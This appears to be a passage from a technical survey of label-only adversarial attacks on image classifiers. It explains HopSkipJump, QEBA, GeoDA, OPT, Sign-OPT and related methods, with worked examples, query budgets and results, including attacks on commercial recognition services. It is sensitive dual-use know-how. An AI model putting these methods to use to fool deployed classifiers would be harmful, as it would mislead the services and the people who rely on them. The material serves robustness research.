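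The 33% success rate comes from a tuned version of the Boundary Attack. Brunner and colleagues started from the most similar available picture of the target class and used larger sideways steps and smaller inward steps than the original code. They also replaced the original rule for adapting the step sizes, because the success rates it relied on were too noisy to be useful below 15,000 queries. Their version shrinks both steps after each failure and restores them after a success. An attack counted as successful if the L2 distance was below 25.89, the length of a change that shifts every color value by 0.05. This is easier to achieve than Ilyas and colleagues' limit of 0.05 on each value separately.

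The attackers then improved the random draws, which had given a success rate of 33%. On its own, smooth noise, in which neighboring pixels change together, raised the rate to 57%. Concentrating the noise where the current image and the original differ most raised it to 44%, and biasing the noise toward the gradient of a surrogate model raised it to 38%. All three together reached 85%, with a median of 5,432 queries. The model returned only a single label throughout, so the whole gain came from the attackers' knowledge of images and their surrogate model. Later label-only attacks changed the method itself. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), for example, estimates a gradient direction from labels.

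### Defensively distilled networks

Defensive distillation was a well-known defense that changed a model's scores. It divides every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax. The defender trains one network at a high T, trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's scores at that T, and then runs the second network at T = 1.

Switching the temperature back to 1 makes the scores extreme. If the distilled network learned to give the cat photograph from the first section its usual scores at a temperature of 20, its logits would have to be 20 times as large: 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0. At a temperature of 1, tiger cat scores 0.999999998 and lynx about 0.000000002. The scores are saturated, which means small changes to the image barely move them, and the gradient of the training loss is close to zero.

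Gradient-based attacks at first succeeded only 0.5% of the time against such networks, down from nearly 100%. Carlini and Wagner then computed gradients from the logits, which do not saturate, and the success rate returned to almost 100%. The defense had masked the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later found the same weakness in other defenses (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*).

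An attacker who sees only labels cannot use the logits, but the Boundary Attack does not require them. Brendel and colleagues ran it against distilled networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. FGSM failed against the distilled networks on both datasets.

| Dataset | Median squared change, standard network | Median squared change, distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0036 | 0.0042 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |

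The L2 size of the changes grew by 8% on MNIST and by about 50% on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar and conclude that distillation adds no significant robustness. The increase on CIFAR-10 isn't negligible, but it may arise because distillation trains a new network whose decision boundary lies somewhat farther from the images. Even with the increase, the typical change was less than one level out of 255.

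Hiding or flattening the scores does not hinder the Boundary Attack, because it leaves the decision boundary where it is. As long as the service returns the same top class for each query, the attack accepts and rejects the same steps and finishes with the same image.

### Clarifai's brand and celebrity models

Ilyas and colleagues used the service's scores in their Google Cloud Vision example, so it did not show whether a commercial model could withstand a label-only attack. Brendel and colleagues tested two Clarifai models, one that recognizes more than 500 brands and one that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned a confidence score for each name it found, but the researchers gave the attack only the name with the highest score.

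The Clarifai experiment used several pictures with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped to a square and reduced to 100 by 100 pixels. Clarifai identified all of them correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if the model then gave a different name or none.

Brendel and colleagues show five results for each model. After the attack, Clarifai labeled four of the five brand pictures "No Logo" and the fifth "Warner Brothers". It identified each of the five celebrities as someone else.

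The changes were mostly much larger than on the ImageNet models. The mean squared change was again around 10⁻⁷ for a few pictures, including the Shell and SAP logos, but for most it was between 0.001 and 0.01, or roughly 8 to 25 levels out of 255 per color value. Some pictures had slightly noticeable noise, but most still looked nearly the same as the originals.

Brendel and colleagues concluded that Clarifai's models were harder to attack. But they don't report how many calls they made, and in the ImageNet run above the squared change was still 0.008 after 1,053 calls. The larger changes could therefore come from a shorter search, a sturdier model, or both. They also don't report a success rate or how many pictures they tried, so the test shows that a label-only attack on a commercial service is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works.

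Brunner and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision without using its scores. For a picture of a person, they needed 346 queries to make the top label contain the word "bear" and to remove all labels such as "face" and "person". The change to the picture was still visible. In a street scene, they removed every label related to pedestrians with 1,000 queries. They used the names of all the returned labels, which gave them more information than a single label would have.

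## HopSkipJump and the estimation of gradients from labels

The Boundary Attack discards every trial image that the model classifies correctly, although each one shows that a particular direction was bad. The attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in *HopSkipJumpAttack* uses those images too. It submits a batch of slightly altered images at the decision boundary, records which side each one falls on, and combines the results into an estimated gradient.

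HopSkipJump estimates the gradient of the margin. In a targeted attack, the margin is the target class's score minus the highest other score. In an untargeted attack, it is the highest wrong score minus the correct class's score. The margin is zero on the decision boundary and positive on the attacker's side, so its gradient at the boundary points along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Under label-only output, the attacker sees only whether the margin is positive.

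### Search, probe, step

An untargeted attack starts by mixing more and more random noise into the original image until the label changes. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class. The attacker then repeats three steps.

1. **Binary search.** The attacker draws a line between the original and the current image and tests its midpoint. If the model misclassifies the midpoint, it becomes the new far end of the line, and if not, it becomes the new near end. Each query halves the line, and the attacker finally keeps the misclassified end.
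2. **Gradient direction.** The attacker adds B short random changes to this boundary image, one at a time, and reads the label for each.
3. **Step.** The attacker moves the image along the estimated direction by r/√t, where r is its distance from the original and t is the number of the iteration. If the model classifies the result correctly, the attacker halves the step until it doesn't.

The next binary search pulls the image back toward the original and usually reaches the boundary at a closer point than before. The estimate in step 2 is

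g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu) · u

Here each u is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small probe length, and φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the probe and −1 if it doesn't. In a targeted attack, φ is +1 only if the model assigns the probe to the target class. The formula has the same form as the NES estimate, with a plus or minus sign in place of the difference between two scores.

The two-pixel example from the previous section, where the boundary lies at a first-pixel value of 3, shows one iteration. The binary search moves the starting image to (3, 3.58), at a distance of 4.67. The attacker then sends four probes.

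| Probe direction | Label | φ | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | wrong | +1 | (0.94, 0.34) |
| 100° | correct | −1 | (0.17, −0.98) |
| 200° | correct | −1 | (0.94, 0.34) |
| 290° | wrong | +1 | (0.34, −0.94) |

The average is (0.60, −0.31), which is 27 degrees from the true normal, (1, 0). A step of 4.67 in this direction leads to (7.14, 1.43), and the next binary search brings the image back to (3, 0.60). The distance is now 3.06, and the smallest possible is 3. The Boundary Attack was still at 3.28 after six tries.

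For L-infinity distance, the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry of g and replaces the pull toward the original with a clip that limits how far each pixel value can be from its original value. Chen and colleagues prove that the L2 version converges to a point where the normal lies along the line to the original, as it does at the closest adversarial example. The proof assumes two classes, an exact gradient, and step sizes that shrink slightly faster than the r/√t used in the attack.

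### Why the probes have to be at the boundary

Probes sent from well inside the misclassified region all return the same label, as the noisy copies used by Ilyas and colleagues do there. The gradient estimate g is then just an average of random directions.

How close the image must be to the boundary depends on the dimension d, the number of color values. A random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/√d along the normal, so a probe of length δ moves the image toward or away from the boundary by about δ/√d. If the image is much farther from the boundary than that, nearly all the labels agree. Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d of the image's distance from the original, so the binary search has to locate the boundary to within about 1/d^1.5 of that distance. For a 224-by-224 color image, where d is 150,528, this is one part in 58 million and takes 26 halvings. Longer probes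 would allow a less exact search, but the curvature of the boundary would distort their labels more.

Probes this short work only if the model accepts unrounded numbers. For an image at a distance of 10, the published rule gives a probe length of 0.00007, which shifts a typical color value by about 0.00004 of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary image file would round this change away, so an attacker who has to upload such files needs longer probes.

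Even after 26 halvings the image is slightly on the wrong side, so more probes return +1 than −1. Chen and colleagues correct for the imbalance by subtracting the average label from every label:

g = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ [φ(x + δu) − φ̄] · u

Suppose 90 of 100 probes return +1 and 10 return −1, so the average φ̄ is 0.8. Subtracting this average gives each of the 90 common answers a weight of 0.2 and each of the 10 rare ones a weight of −1.8. The random directions average out to zero over many draws, so subtracting a constant multiple of them leaves the expected estimate unchanged. But the root-mean-square weight falls from 1 to 0.6, which reduces the random error. The correction makes almost no difference when the labels split evenly. With 100 probes, it starts to help at a split of roughly 55 to 45.

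### What a label costs compared with a score

The calculation below, which Chen and colleagues do not make, uses the estimator to work out how much information about the gradient's direction an attacker loses when the service hides its scores. It assumes an image exactly on a flat boundary and a number of probes B much smaller than d.

Let n be the unit normal, and let a = n · u be the component of a probe u along it. An attacker who sees only labels learns only the sign of a, while one who sees exact score differences learns a itself, up to a constant factor. The quality of an estimate g is its cosine with n, which is the component of g along n divided by the length of g. The cosine is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a useless one.

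| | Labels | Exact score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate g | (1/B) · Σ sign(a) · u | (1/B) · Σ a · u |
| Expected component along n | average of \|a\| = √(2/(πd)) | average of a² = 1/d |
| Length of g | 1/√B | 1/√(Bd) |
| Cosine | √(2B/(πd)) | √(B/d) |

The component a follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, so its average absolute value is √(2/(πd)). The lengths follow because a few random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another.

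For d = 150,528 and B = 100, the cosine is about 0.021 from labels and 0.026 from scores. The ratio is √(2/π), or about 0.80, for any B and d. An attacker with only labels therefore needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many probes to match the cosine from scores. The loss is small because the attacker already learns from the sign which way each probe points, and the score adds only how much weight to give it.

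Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved in *QEBA* that, for exactly perpendicular probes, the expected cosine is c · √(B/d), with c between 2/π and 1. This supports the label half of the calculation, and they give a value of about 0.02 for the same d and B.

A factor of 1.57 is far below the 54-fold difference in queries between the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues and their attack with one visible score. Their label-only attack uses 2,500 queries per gradient. If an attacker spent those queries on separate probes at the boundary, the expected cosine with the true gradient on Inception-v3 would be about 0.077. The 25 pairs of probes in their NES estimate would give about 0.010, even with exact scores. Most of the 54-fold increase in queries therefore came from the algorithm rather than from hiding the scores.

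The factor of 1.57 applies only to estimating the direction. An attacker who sees scores can estimate a gradient anywhere, including at the original photograph, and doesn't have to return to the boundary before every estimate. This is one reason score-based attacks still led by a wide margin in the tests by Suya and colleagues.

### How far 1,000 queries go

A direction with a cosine of 0.021 is almost perpendicular to the right one, but it is still about eight times better than a single random direction. HopSkipJump improves the estimate by using 100 · √t probes in iteration t. The first five iterations use 100, 141, 173, 200 and 224 probes, or 838 in total. Their binary searches add 130 queries, their steps add at least 5, and one last search adds 26. The total is at least 999, not counting the few queries needed to find a starting image, so a budget of 1,000 queries allows about five gradient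 estimates.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 network using 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs from 10 classes. The table gives median L2 distances, followed in brackets by the typical change per color value on a 0–255 scale.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 (24) | 31.95 (21) | 2.71 (1.8) |
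| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 (6.4) | 2.30 (1.5) | 0.84 (0.6) |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 (58) | 82.91 (54) | 40.92 (27) |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 (47) | 38.79 (25) | 10.95 (7.2) |

In both untargeted and targeted attacks, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. After 1,000 queries, a typical change of six levels is hard to see in most photographs. With 10,000 to 15,000 queries, the untargeted attack matched the distance of 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner's attack reached with full access to the model, although theirs was targeted, which is harder.

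The Boundary Attack may be somewhat better than these medians suggest. The single run that Brendel and colleagues published reached a distance of about 3.4 after 5,601 calls, while the median here was still 31.95 after 5,000. Either that run was lucky or the attack is very sensitive to its settings.

The L-infinity results allow a rough comparison with the 0.05 bound that Ilyas and colleagues used. Untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. In targeted attacks the median was 0.329 after 1,000 queries and 0.091 after 20,000, so fewer than half of the images met the bound even then.

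### Why targeted attacks remain expensive

An untargeted attack on the cat photograph succeeds with any image that the model assigns to a wrong class, including "bus". The closest "bus" image is therefore at least as far from the photograph as the closest image assigned to any wrong class, and it is usually much farther. Swaminathan and Akgün also note that the region belonging to a single target class is narrow.

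The gap widens with the number of classes. After 20,000 queries, targeted HopSkipJump ended 1.6 times as far from the original as the untargeted version on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the ratio was about 5, and on ImageNet it was 13. (The two CIFAR figures are for ResNet models. ImageNet also has larger images, so the last ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the classes.)

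The attack's result also depends on its starting image. Mixing noise into the original cat photograph preserves some of its content, while a random photograph of a bus shares none of it. Chen and colleagues warn that an attack starting from such a photograph can end at a poor local minimum, where every small move along the boundary leads away from the original even though a closer "bus" image exists elsewhere. They found that a targeted change on ImageNet becomes hard to see only after 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

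### Models without a useful gradient

HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the boundary, so it doesn't need the model's own gradient to be informative. On a defensively distilled network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a model that has no gradient. It turns every pixel black or white and passes the result to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. With the cutoff at middle gray, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at a median of 5 after 25,000 queries.

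Adversarial training held up much better. On an MNIST network trained this way, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3, even with 50,000 queries. A standard attack with full access to the network, including its gradients, did no better, succeeding on 7.4%, so the protection came from the network's decision boundary.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a service could hinder such attacks by limiting queries near the boundary or by answering "unknown" when its confidence is low, but they tested neither idea. The estimator works at any boundary where the result of a yes-or-no test changes, including the boundary of an "unknown" region.

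### Choosing better probes

The cosine formula suggests that an attacker can save queries by drawing the probes from a set of directions that has fewer dimensions than the image has pixels but is likely to contain much of the gradient. Li and colleagues do this in QEBA, which otherwise follows the three steps of HopSkipJump. If the set has n dimensions and contains a share ρ of the gradient's length, the expected cosine becomes c · ρ · √(B/n).

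They used sets with 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of the original 150,528, and found that ρ could reach 0.5. By their formula, this doubles the cosine to about 0.041, the same gain as using four times as many probes. They report about 0.06, which doesn't fit the formula. A randomly chosen set of the same size would contain only a quarter of the gradient's length, so it would bring no benefit.

QEBA has three versions. The first draws noise on a 56-by-56-pixel grid and enlarges it smoothly, the second uses only the low-frequency patterns that image compression preserves, and the third uses the main components of gradients computed on five surrogate models. Li and colleagues compared them with HopSkipJump in targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 network, using 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures. The table shows success rates for two limits on the typical change per color value.

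| Limit in levels of 255 | Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 16% | 36–42% |
| 8 | 10,000 | 50% | 74–76% |
| 8 | 20,000 | 84% | 96–98% |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 6% | 20–32% |
| 2.5 | 20,000 | 28% | 66–70% |

QEBA needed roughly half as many queries for a similar success rate. With only 50 pairs, the differences among its three versions could be due to chance. The surrogate models had no visible advantage over simple smooth noise.

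Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, using only the yes-or-no decision. Uploaded pictures store color levels as whole numbers, so they rounded each probe before uploading it and used the rounded change in the gradient estimate. They tested one pair of pictures on each service. On Face++, the attack had to make a picture of a woman match a man, and the HopSkipJump result still showed two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries. The QEBA versions produced smaller, smoother changes.

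Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They apply the same sign-weighted estimator to random changes in the code. Each probe adds the difference between two rebuilt images to the original photograph, so the blur from rebuilding largely cancels out. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, they report changes to the image six times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks.

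### Using the normal more directly

The second saving comes from how the attacker uses the estimate. HopSkipJump takes a step from the boundary image, while *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) starts again from the original image and moves along the estimated normal until the label changes. If the boundary is flat, the exact normal leads straight to the closest adversarial example. An estimate whose cosine with the exact normal is c reaches the boundary at 1/c times the shortest distance, which is about 48 times for a cosine of 0.021.

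The last estimate therefore matters most, and early ones can be rough. Rahmati and colleagues prove that the best plan multiplies the number of probes by a constant factor at each iteration. With their chosen setting, the first iteration uses 70 probes, and each later one uses about 41% more than the one before.

They compared the attacks on 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network, in untargeted attacks only. These are the median L2 distances.

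| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, all directions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low-frequency directions | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

GeoDA performed best at every budget, but HopSkipJump did worse here than in its own paper, which gives 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84. The last two figures are better than GeoDA's best. The images differed and the settings may have too, so the size of GeoDA's advantage is uncertain. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, has a separate framework for judging when results from different papers are comparable.

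Later attacks drop the assumption that the boundary is flat over long distances. According to *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025), the attack CGBA searches along a half circle in the plane that contains the current adversarial image and the estimated normal. The diameter of the half circle joins the original image to the current one. If the boundary is flat, the line from the original to the closest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle, which places that point on the half circle. If the boundary is curved, the half circle still crosses it somewhere.

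Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, mix the current direction with the normal to the decision boundary. Giving the normal a small weight shortens the distance to the boundary, but too large a weight lengthens it again. They use binary search to find the weight at which the distance returns to its starting value, then take two thirds of that weight, which they found to be close to the best choice. The same weight helps them detect when the attack is stuck in a local minimum.

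Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested TtBA and HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 in untargeted attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. TtBA succeeded on 32.5% of images with 1,000 queries and 67.5% with 5,000, while HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.5% and 21.0%. With 500 queries or fewer, TtBA's success rate was slightly lower than HopSkipJump's.

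The 21.0% figure is hard to reconcile with earlier tests on the same type of network. At 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L-infinity distance was 0.017 in its own paper and 0.031 in Rahmati and colleagues' run. Both medians are below 0.05, so the attack must have succeeded on at least half of the images in each test. Liu and colleagues probably ran HopSkipJump with unfavorable settings, so TtBA's real lead at 5,000 queries may be much smaller than 46 percentage points.

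## OPT and Sign-OPT, which measure distance to the decision boundary

A group of attacks related to HopSkipJump uses labels to measure how far away the decision boundary is, rather than which way it faces. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) started this approach with an attack called OPT. The attacker turns a series of labels into a number that changes gradually with the image, which is the kind of information that label-only output is meant to withhold.

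### Distance as a replacement for the score

OPT splits every change to an image into a direction θ and a length λ. Let x be the original image, y its correct label, and f the model's rule from images to labels. For an untargeted attack, the function g gives the distance at which the label changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y

Dividing θ by its length ‖θ‖ makes λ the L2 distance from the original. In a targeted attack, the condition is that the label equals the target class. The direction with the smallest g leads to the closest adversarial example, so the attacker tries to minimize g over all directions.

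Most small changes of direction alter g, even though most small changes to an image leave its label the same. In the earlier two-pixel example, the label is wrong wherever the first value exceeds 3. A ray at angle φ above the horizontal axis reaches the boundary at a distance of 3/cos φ, which is 4.67 at 50 degrees, 4.57 at 49 degrees and 3 at 0 degrees. An attacker who can compute these distances can tell that turning from 50 to 49 degrees helps.

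Cheng and colleagues describe g as usually continuous. They plotted it for three classifiers with two input values each, and the curve had no jumps, even for a decision-tree model whose own output jumps. But g can jump if one ray passes through a small pocket of wrong labels near the original and a slightly rotated ray misses the pocket and reaches the boundary much farther out.

### One search, query by query

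To find g for a new direction, the attacker walks outward in coarse steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last step. In the two-pixel example at 50 degrees, with a coarse step of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the search takes 12 queries.

| Query | Distance tried | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | correct each time | not yet known |
| 5 | 5 | wrong | 4 and 5 |
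| 6 | 4.5 | correct | 4.5 and 5 |
| 7 | 4.75 | wrong | 4.5 and 4.75 |
| 8 | 4.625 | correct | 4.625 and 4.75 |
| 9 | 4.688 | wrong | 4.625 and 4.688 |
| 10 | 4.656 | correct | 4.656 and 4.688 |
| 11 | 4.672 | wrong | 4.656 and 4.672 |
| 12 | 4.664 | correct | 4.664 and 4.672 |

The attacker keeps the misclassified end, 4.672. The true distance is 4.667. The coarse walk matters because the label can change several times along a ray, and a binary search over the whole ray might find one of the later changes instead of the first.

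A search in a nearby direction can start from the known distance. Suppose the attacker turns to 49 degrees. The label at 4.672 is wrong, so the attacker shortens the distance by 1% at a time. The labels at 4.625 and 4.579 are also wrong, and the one at 4.533 is correct. The attacker then halves the interval between 4.533 and 4.579 four times and gets a distance of 4.577, about 0.095 shorter than before the turn. The search takes eight queries in total.

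Real attacks compare much smaller turns, so they need a much more precise search. Each additional decimal digit of precision takes three or four more queries. One search takes tens of queries, according to a later paper by OPT's developers.

### How OPT uses the distance

OPT estimates the gradient of g in the same way as NES estimates the gradient of a score. The attacker draws n random directions u, measures g after a small turn toward each of them, and computes

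(1/n) · Σ [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u

where β sets the size of the turn. The attacker then moves θ the opposite way, trying several step sizes. Cheng and colleagues used n = 20 and β = 0.005. At 20 queries per search, the 20 new distances take about 400 queries per step, not counting those spent on the step size.

In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 network with 100 ImageNet images, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 4.71 after about 125,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack. With roughly twice as many queries, the averages were 3.11 and 3.77. This lead was smaller than on MNIST, where the OPT paper reports a three- to fourfold saving in queries. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the two attacks were about equally efficient for the first 60,000 queries, and OPT ended with slightly larger changes to the images.

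OPT also works on models without gradients. On MNIST, Cheng and colleagues attacked a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model classified 98% of the digits correctly, and the attack reduced the average distance to 0.56 after about 12,000 queries. For a neural network on the same dataset, the average distance was still 1.05 after 52,000 queries.

### Sign-OPT and the one-query test

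OPT uses most of its queries to measure exact distances, but the attacker mainly needs to know whether each change of direction shortens or lengthens the distance, which a single query can test. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) based a new attack, Sign-OPT, on this test.

The attacker changes direction slightly and submits an image at the boundary distance found for the previous direction. In the two-pixel example, the boundary is 4.67 away at 50 degrees. At 49 degrees and the same distance, the first value is 3.06 and the label is wrong, so the boundary is closer in this direction. At 51 degrees, the first value is 2.94 and the label is correct, so the boundary is farther away. Each test takes one query, while the search at 49 degrees took eight.

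In general, the result of the test for a random direction u is

s(u) = +1 if f(x + g(θ) · (θ + βu)/‖θ + βu‖) = y, and −1 otherwise

For a small turn, s(u) is the sign of g(θ + βu) − g(θ). A result of −1 is always reliable, because a wrong label at the old distance means the new distance is at most the old one. A result of +1 can be wrong if the new ray has already passed through a thin pocket of wrong labels, but that is unlikely when the turn is tiny.

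The attacker repeats the test for n directions, averages the results into an estimate v, and updates θ with a step size η:

v = (1/n) · Σ s(u) · u

θ ← θ − η · v

Directions that shorten the distance have a sign of −1, so subtracting v moves θ toward them. The attacker then searches for the exact distance along the new θ to use in the next round of tests. The probes are very similar to HopSkipJump's, except that they are all at the same distance from the original.

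Cheng and colleagues chose n = 200 directions after some tuning. Using fewer made the estimate noisier and slowed the attack, but didn't change its final result. Measuring 200 distances by search, at 20 queries each, would take 4,000 queries per step, while finding 200 signs takes 200.

By the calculation in the previous section, 200 signs give as good a direction as about 127 exact differences. That many differences would take too many queries, so OPT uses 20. For a 224-by-224 color image, 20 exact differences give a cosine of about 0.012 with the true gradient of g, and 200 signs give about 0.029. Sign-OPT therefore gets a cosine about 2.5 times as high with roughly half the queries.

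Cheng and colleagues also tried SVM-OPT, a more elaborate way to combine the signs. It uses a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, to find a direction that agrees with all 200 results. SVM-OPT performed about as well as the simple average.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

Cheng and colleagues prove that Sign-OPT approaches a point where g is nearly flat, so that small turns no longer shorten the distance much. With d color values, T steps and n directions per step, the expected size of the gradient of g is at most a constant times

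√(d/T) + d/√n

The proof assumes that g is smooth, meaning its slope changes gradually as the direction turns. It also assumes that the slope has an upper limit and that the distribution of errors in the estimated gradient is symmetric with a single peak. A sharp corner in the decision boundary violates the smoothness assumption.

The bound gives little information about attacks on large images, so the case for Sign-OPT depends on experiments. More steps shrink only the first term. With 150,528 color values and 200 directions, the second term is about 10,600, and reducing it to 1 would take more than 20 billion directions per step. Even if the attack reaches a flat point, that point can be a poor local minimum.

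### Results on ImageNet

The table shows untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 network. An attack counted as successful if the L2 distance was below 3.0, which corresponds to a typical change of about two levels out of 255 per color value. The typical distance is in brackets.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0% (209.63) | 16.6% (17.40) | 41.6% (4.62) |
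| OPT | 2% (83.85) | 14% (16.77) | 34% (4.27) |
| Brunner and colleagues' attack, without its surrogate | 12% (16.69) | 12% (13.27) | 12% (12.88) |
| Sign-OPT | 8% (23.19) | 50% (2.99) | 90% (1.21) |

At 30,000 queries, Sign-OPT's lead over OPT is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 images. OPT and Sign-OPT minimize the same function, so the gain comes from the cheaper test. Measuring distance by full searches had no clear advantage over the Boundary Attack's random walk. (The Boundary Attack's 16.6% and 41.6% cannot be shares of 100 images. They match 2 and 5 out of 12, so that attack may have run on far fewer.)

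Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has full access to the model, succeeded on 80% of the images under the same limit. With enough queries, an attacker who saw only labels succeeded slightly more often.

With 4,000 queries, Sign-OPT was still behind Brunner and colleagues' version of the Boundary Attack, which starts well and then stalls. Sign-OPT first measures the distance to the decision boundary in 100 random directions and keeps the best one, so it uses much of a small query budget before its first update.

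The ImageNet comparison leaves out HopSkipJump. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues found that HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended closer to the original image. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 37.8 for HopSkipJump and 51.1 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, it was 5.6 for HopSkipJump and 4.6 for Sign-OPT.

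### Adding gradients from surrogate models

A cosine of 0.029 leaves a lot of room for improvement, and an attacker may be able to get a better direction from a surrogate model, as Ma and colleagues do. The surrogate's own g is found by a search and has no formula to differentiate, but they prove that its gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's margin at the boundary point along θ. The attacker searches for that point on the surrogate and computes the margin's gradient there, without querying the target.

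Prior-Sign-OPT is the first of two ways to combine the surrogate's gradient with the random directions. It adds the gradient to the list of 200 directions and tests its sign like any other. This gives a good surrogate too little weight. Even if its gradient were exactly right, it would be only one of 200 equally weighted directions, and the combined estimate would have a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the true gradient.

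Prior-OPT merges the random directions into one using their signs. It then uses full searches to measure the slope of g along the merged direction and along the surrogate's gradient, and weights each direction by its slope. With one surrogate, this adds only two searches per step.

Ma and colleagues' formulas show the effect of the weighting. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient on a 224-by-224 color image, Prior-Sign-OPT raises the cosine of the estimate from 0.029 to about 0.036, while Prior-OPT raises it to about 0.104.

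The experiments covered eight ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each, and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions and adapted here as a 1,000-class classifier. The table shows untargeted success rates after 10,000 queries for six of these models. Attacks that rely on surrogate models used two.

| Target model | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 91.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
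| Inception-v4 | 89.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| ViT | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| GC ViT | 85.9% | 92.9% | 98.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 74.7% | 89.2% | 94.5% |
| CLIP | 19.4% | 37.4% | 73.4% |

These success rates are not comparable with those in the 2019 table. Here, an attack succeeds if the distance is below 12.27, or below 16.38 for the two Inception networks, which take larger images. Both limits correspond to a typical change of about eight levels per color value, four times the change allowed in the 2019 table.

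The surrogates helped most on CLIP, even though they were ordinary ImageNet classifiers and CLIP was trained very differently. With five surrogates, Prior-OPT reached 63.0% after 2,000 queries and 89.8% after 10,000. The choice of test images may have made the attack somewhat easier, since Ma and colleagues used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly.

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT's advantage over Sign-OPT faded as the query budget grew. On GC ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 24.7% of images after 5,000 queries, compared with 8.5% for Sign-OPT. After 20,000 queries, the rates were 60.7% and 61.2%. A direction that leads to the target class in the attacked model may lead to another class in the surrogate, and the attacker then has to choose a different target class for the surrogate. When Ma and colleagues used two surrogates without random directions,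 the success rate rose no higher than 12.7%.

### Adding momentum

The attacker can also make better use of earlier steps. Xu and colleagues do this in ARS-OPT, which needs no surrogate. The attack keeps a second direction m, which accumulates past gradient estimates. At each step the attacker

1. mixes the two directions into a look-ahead direction, (1 − α)θ + αm, with α between 0 and 1,
2. estimates the gradient of g there, using signs to find a direction and a full search to measure the slope along it, and
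3. uses the estimate to update both θ and m, with a much larger scaling factor for m.

A variant called PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients in the same way as Prior-OPT.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealized version of the attack, the gap to the shortest possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), which real decision boundaries don't guarantee. A budget of 10,000 queries also allows fewer than 50 steps at 200 signs each, so a rate for large T is a weak guide to how the attack performs in practice.

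They tested the attacks on Inception-v4, Swin Transformer and CLIP, using the same success criterion as Ma and colleagues. The table shows untargeted success rates on CLIP.

| Attack | Surrogates | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | none | 16.2% | 30.7% |
| Prior-OPT | two | 50.1% | 73.4% |
| PARS-OPT | two | 48.7% | 78.8% |

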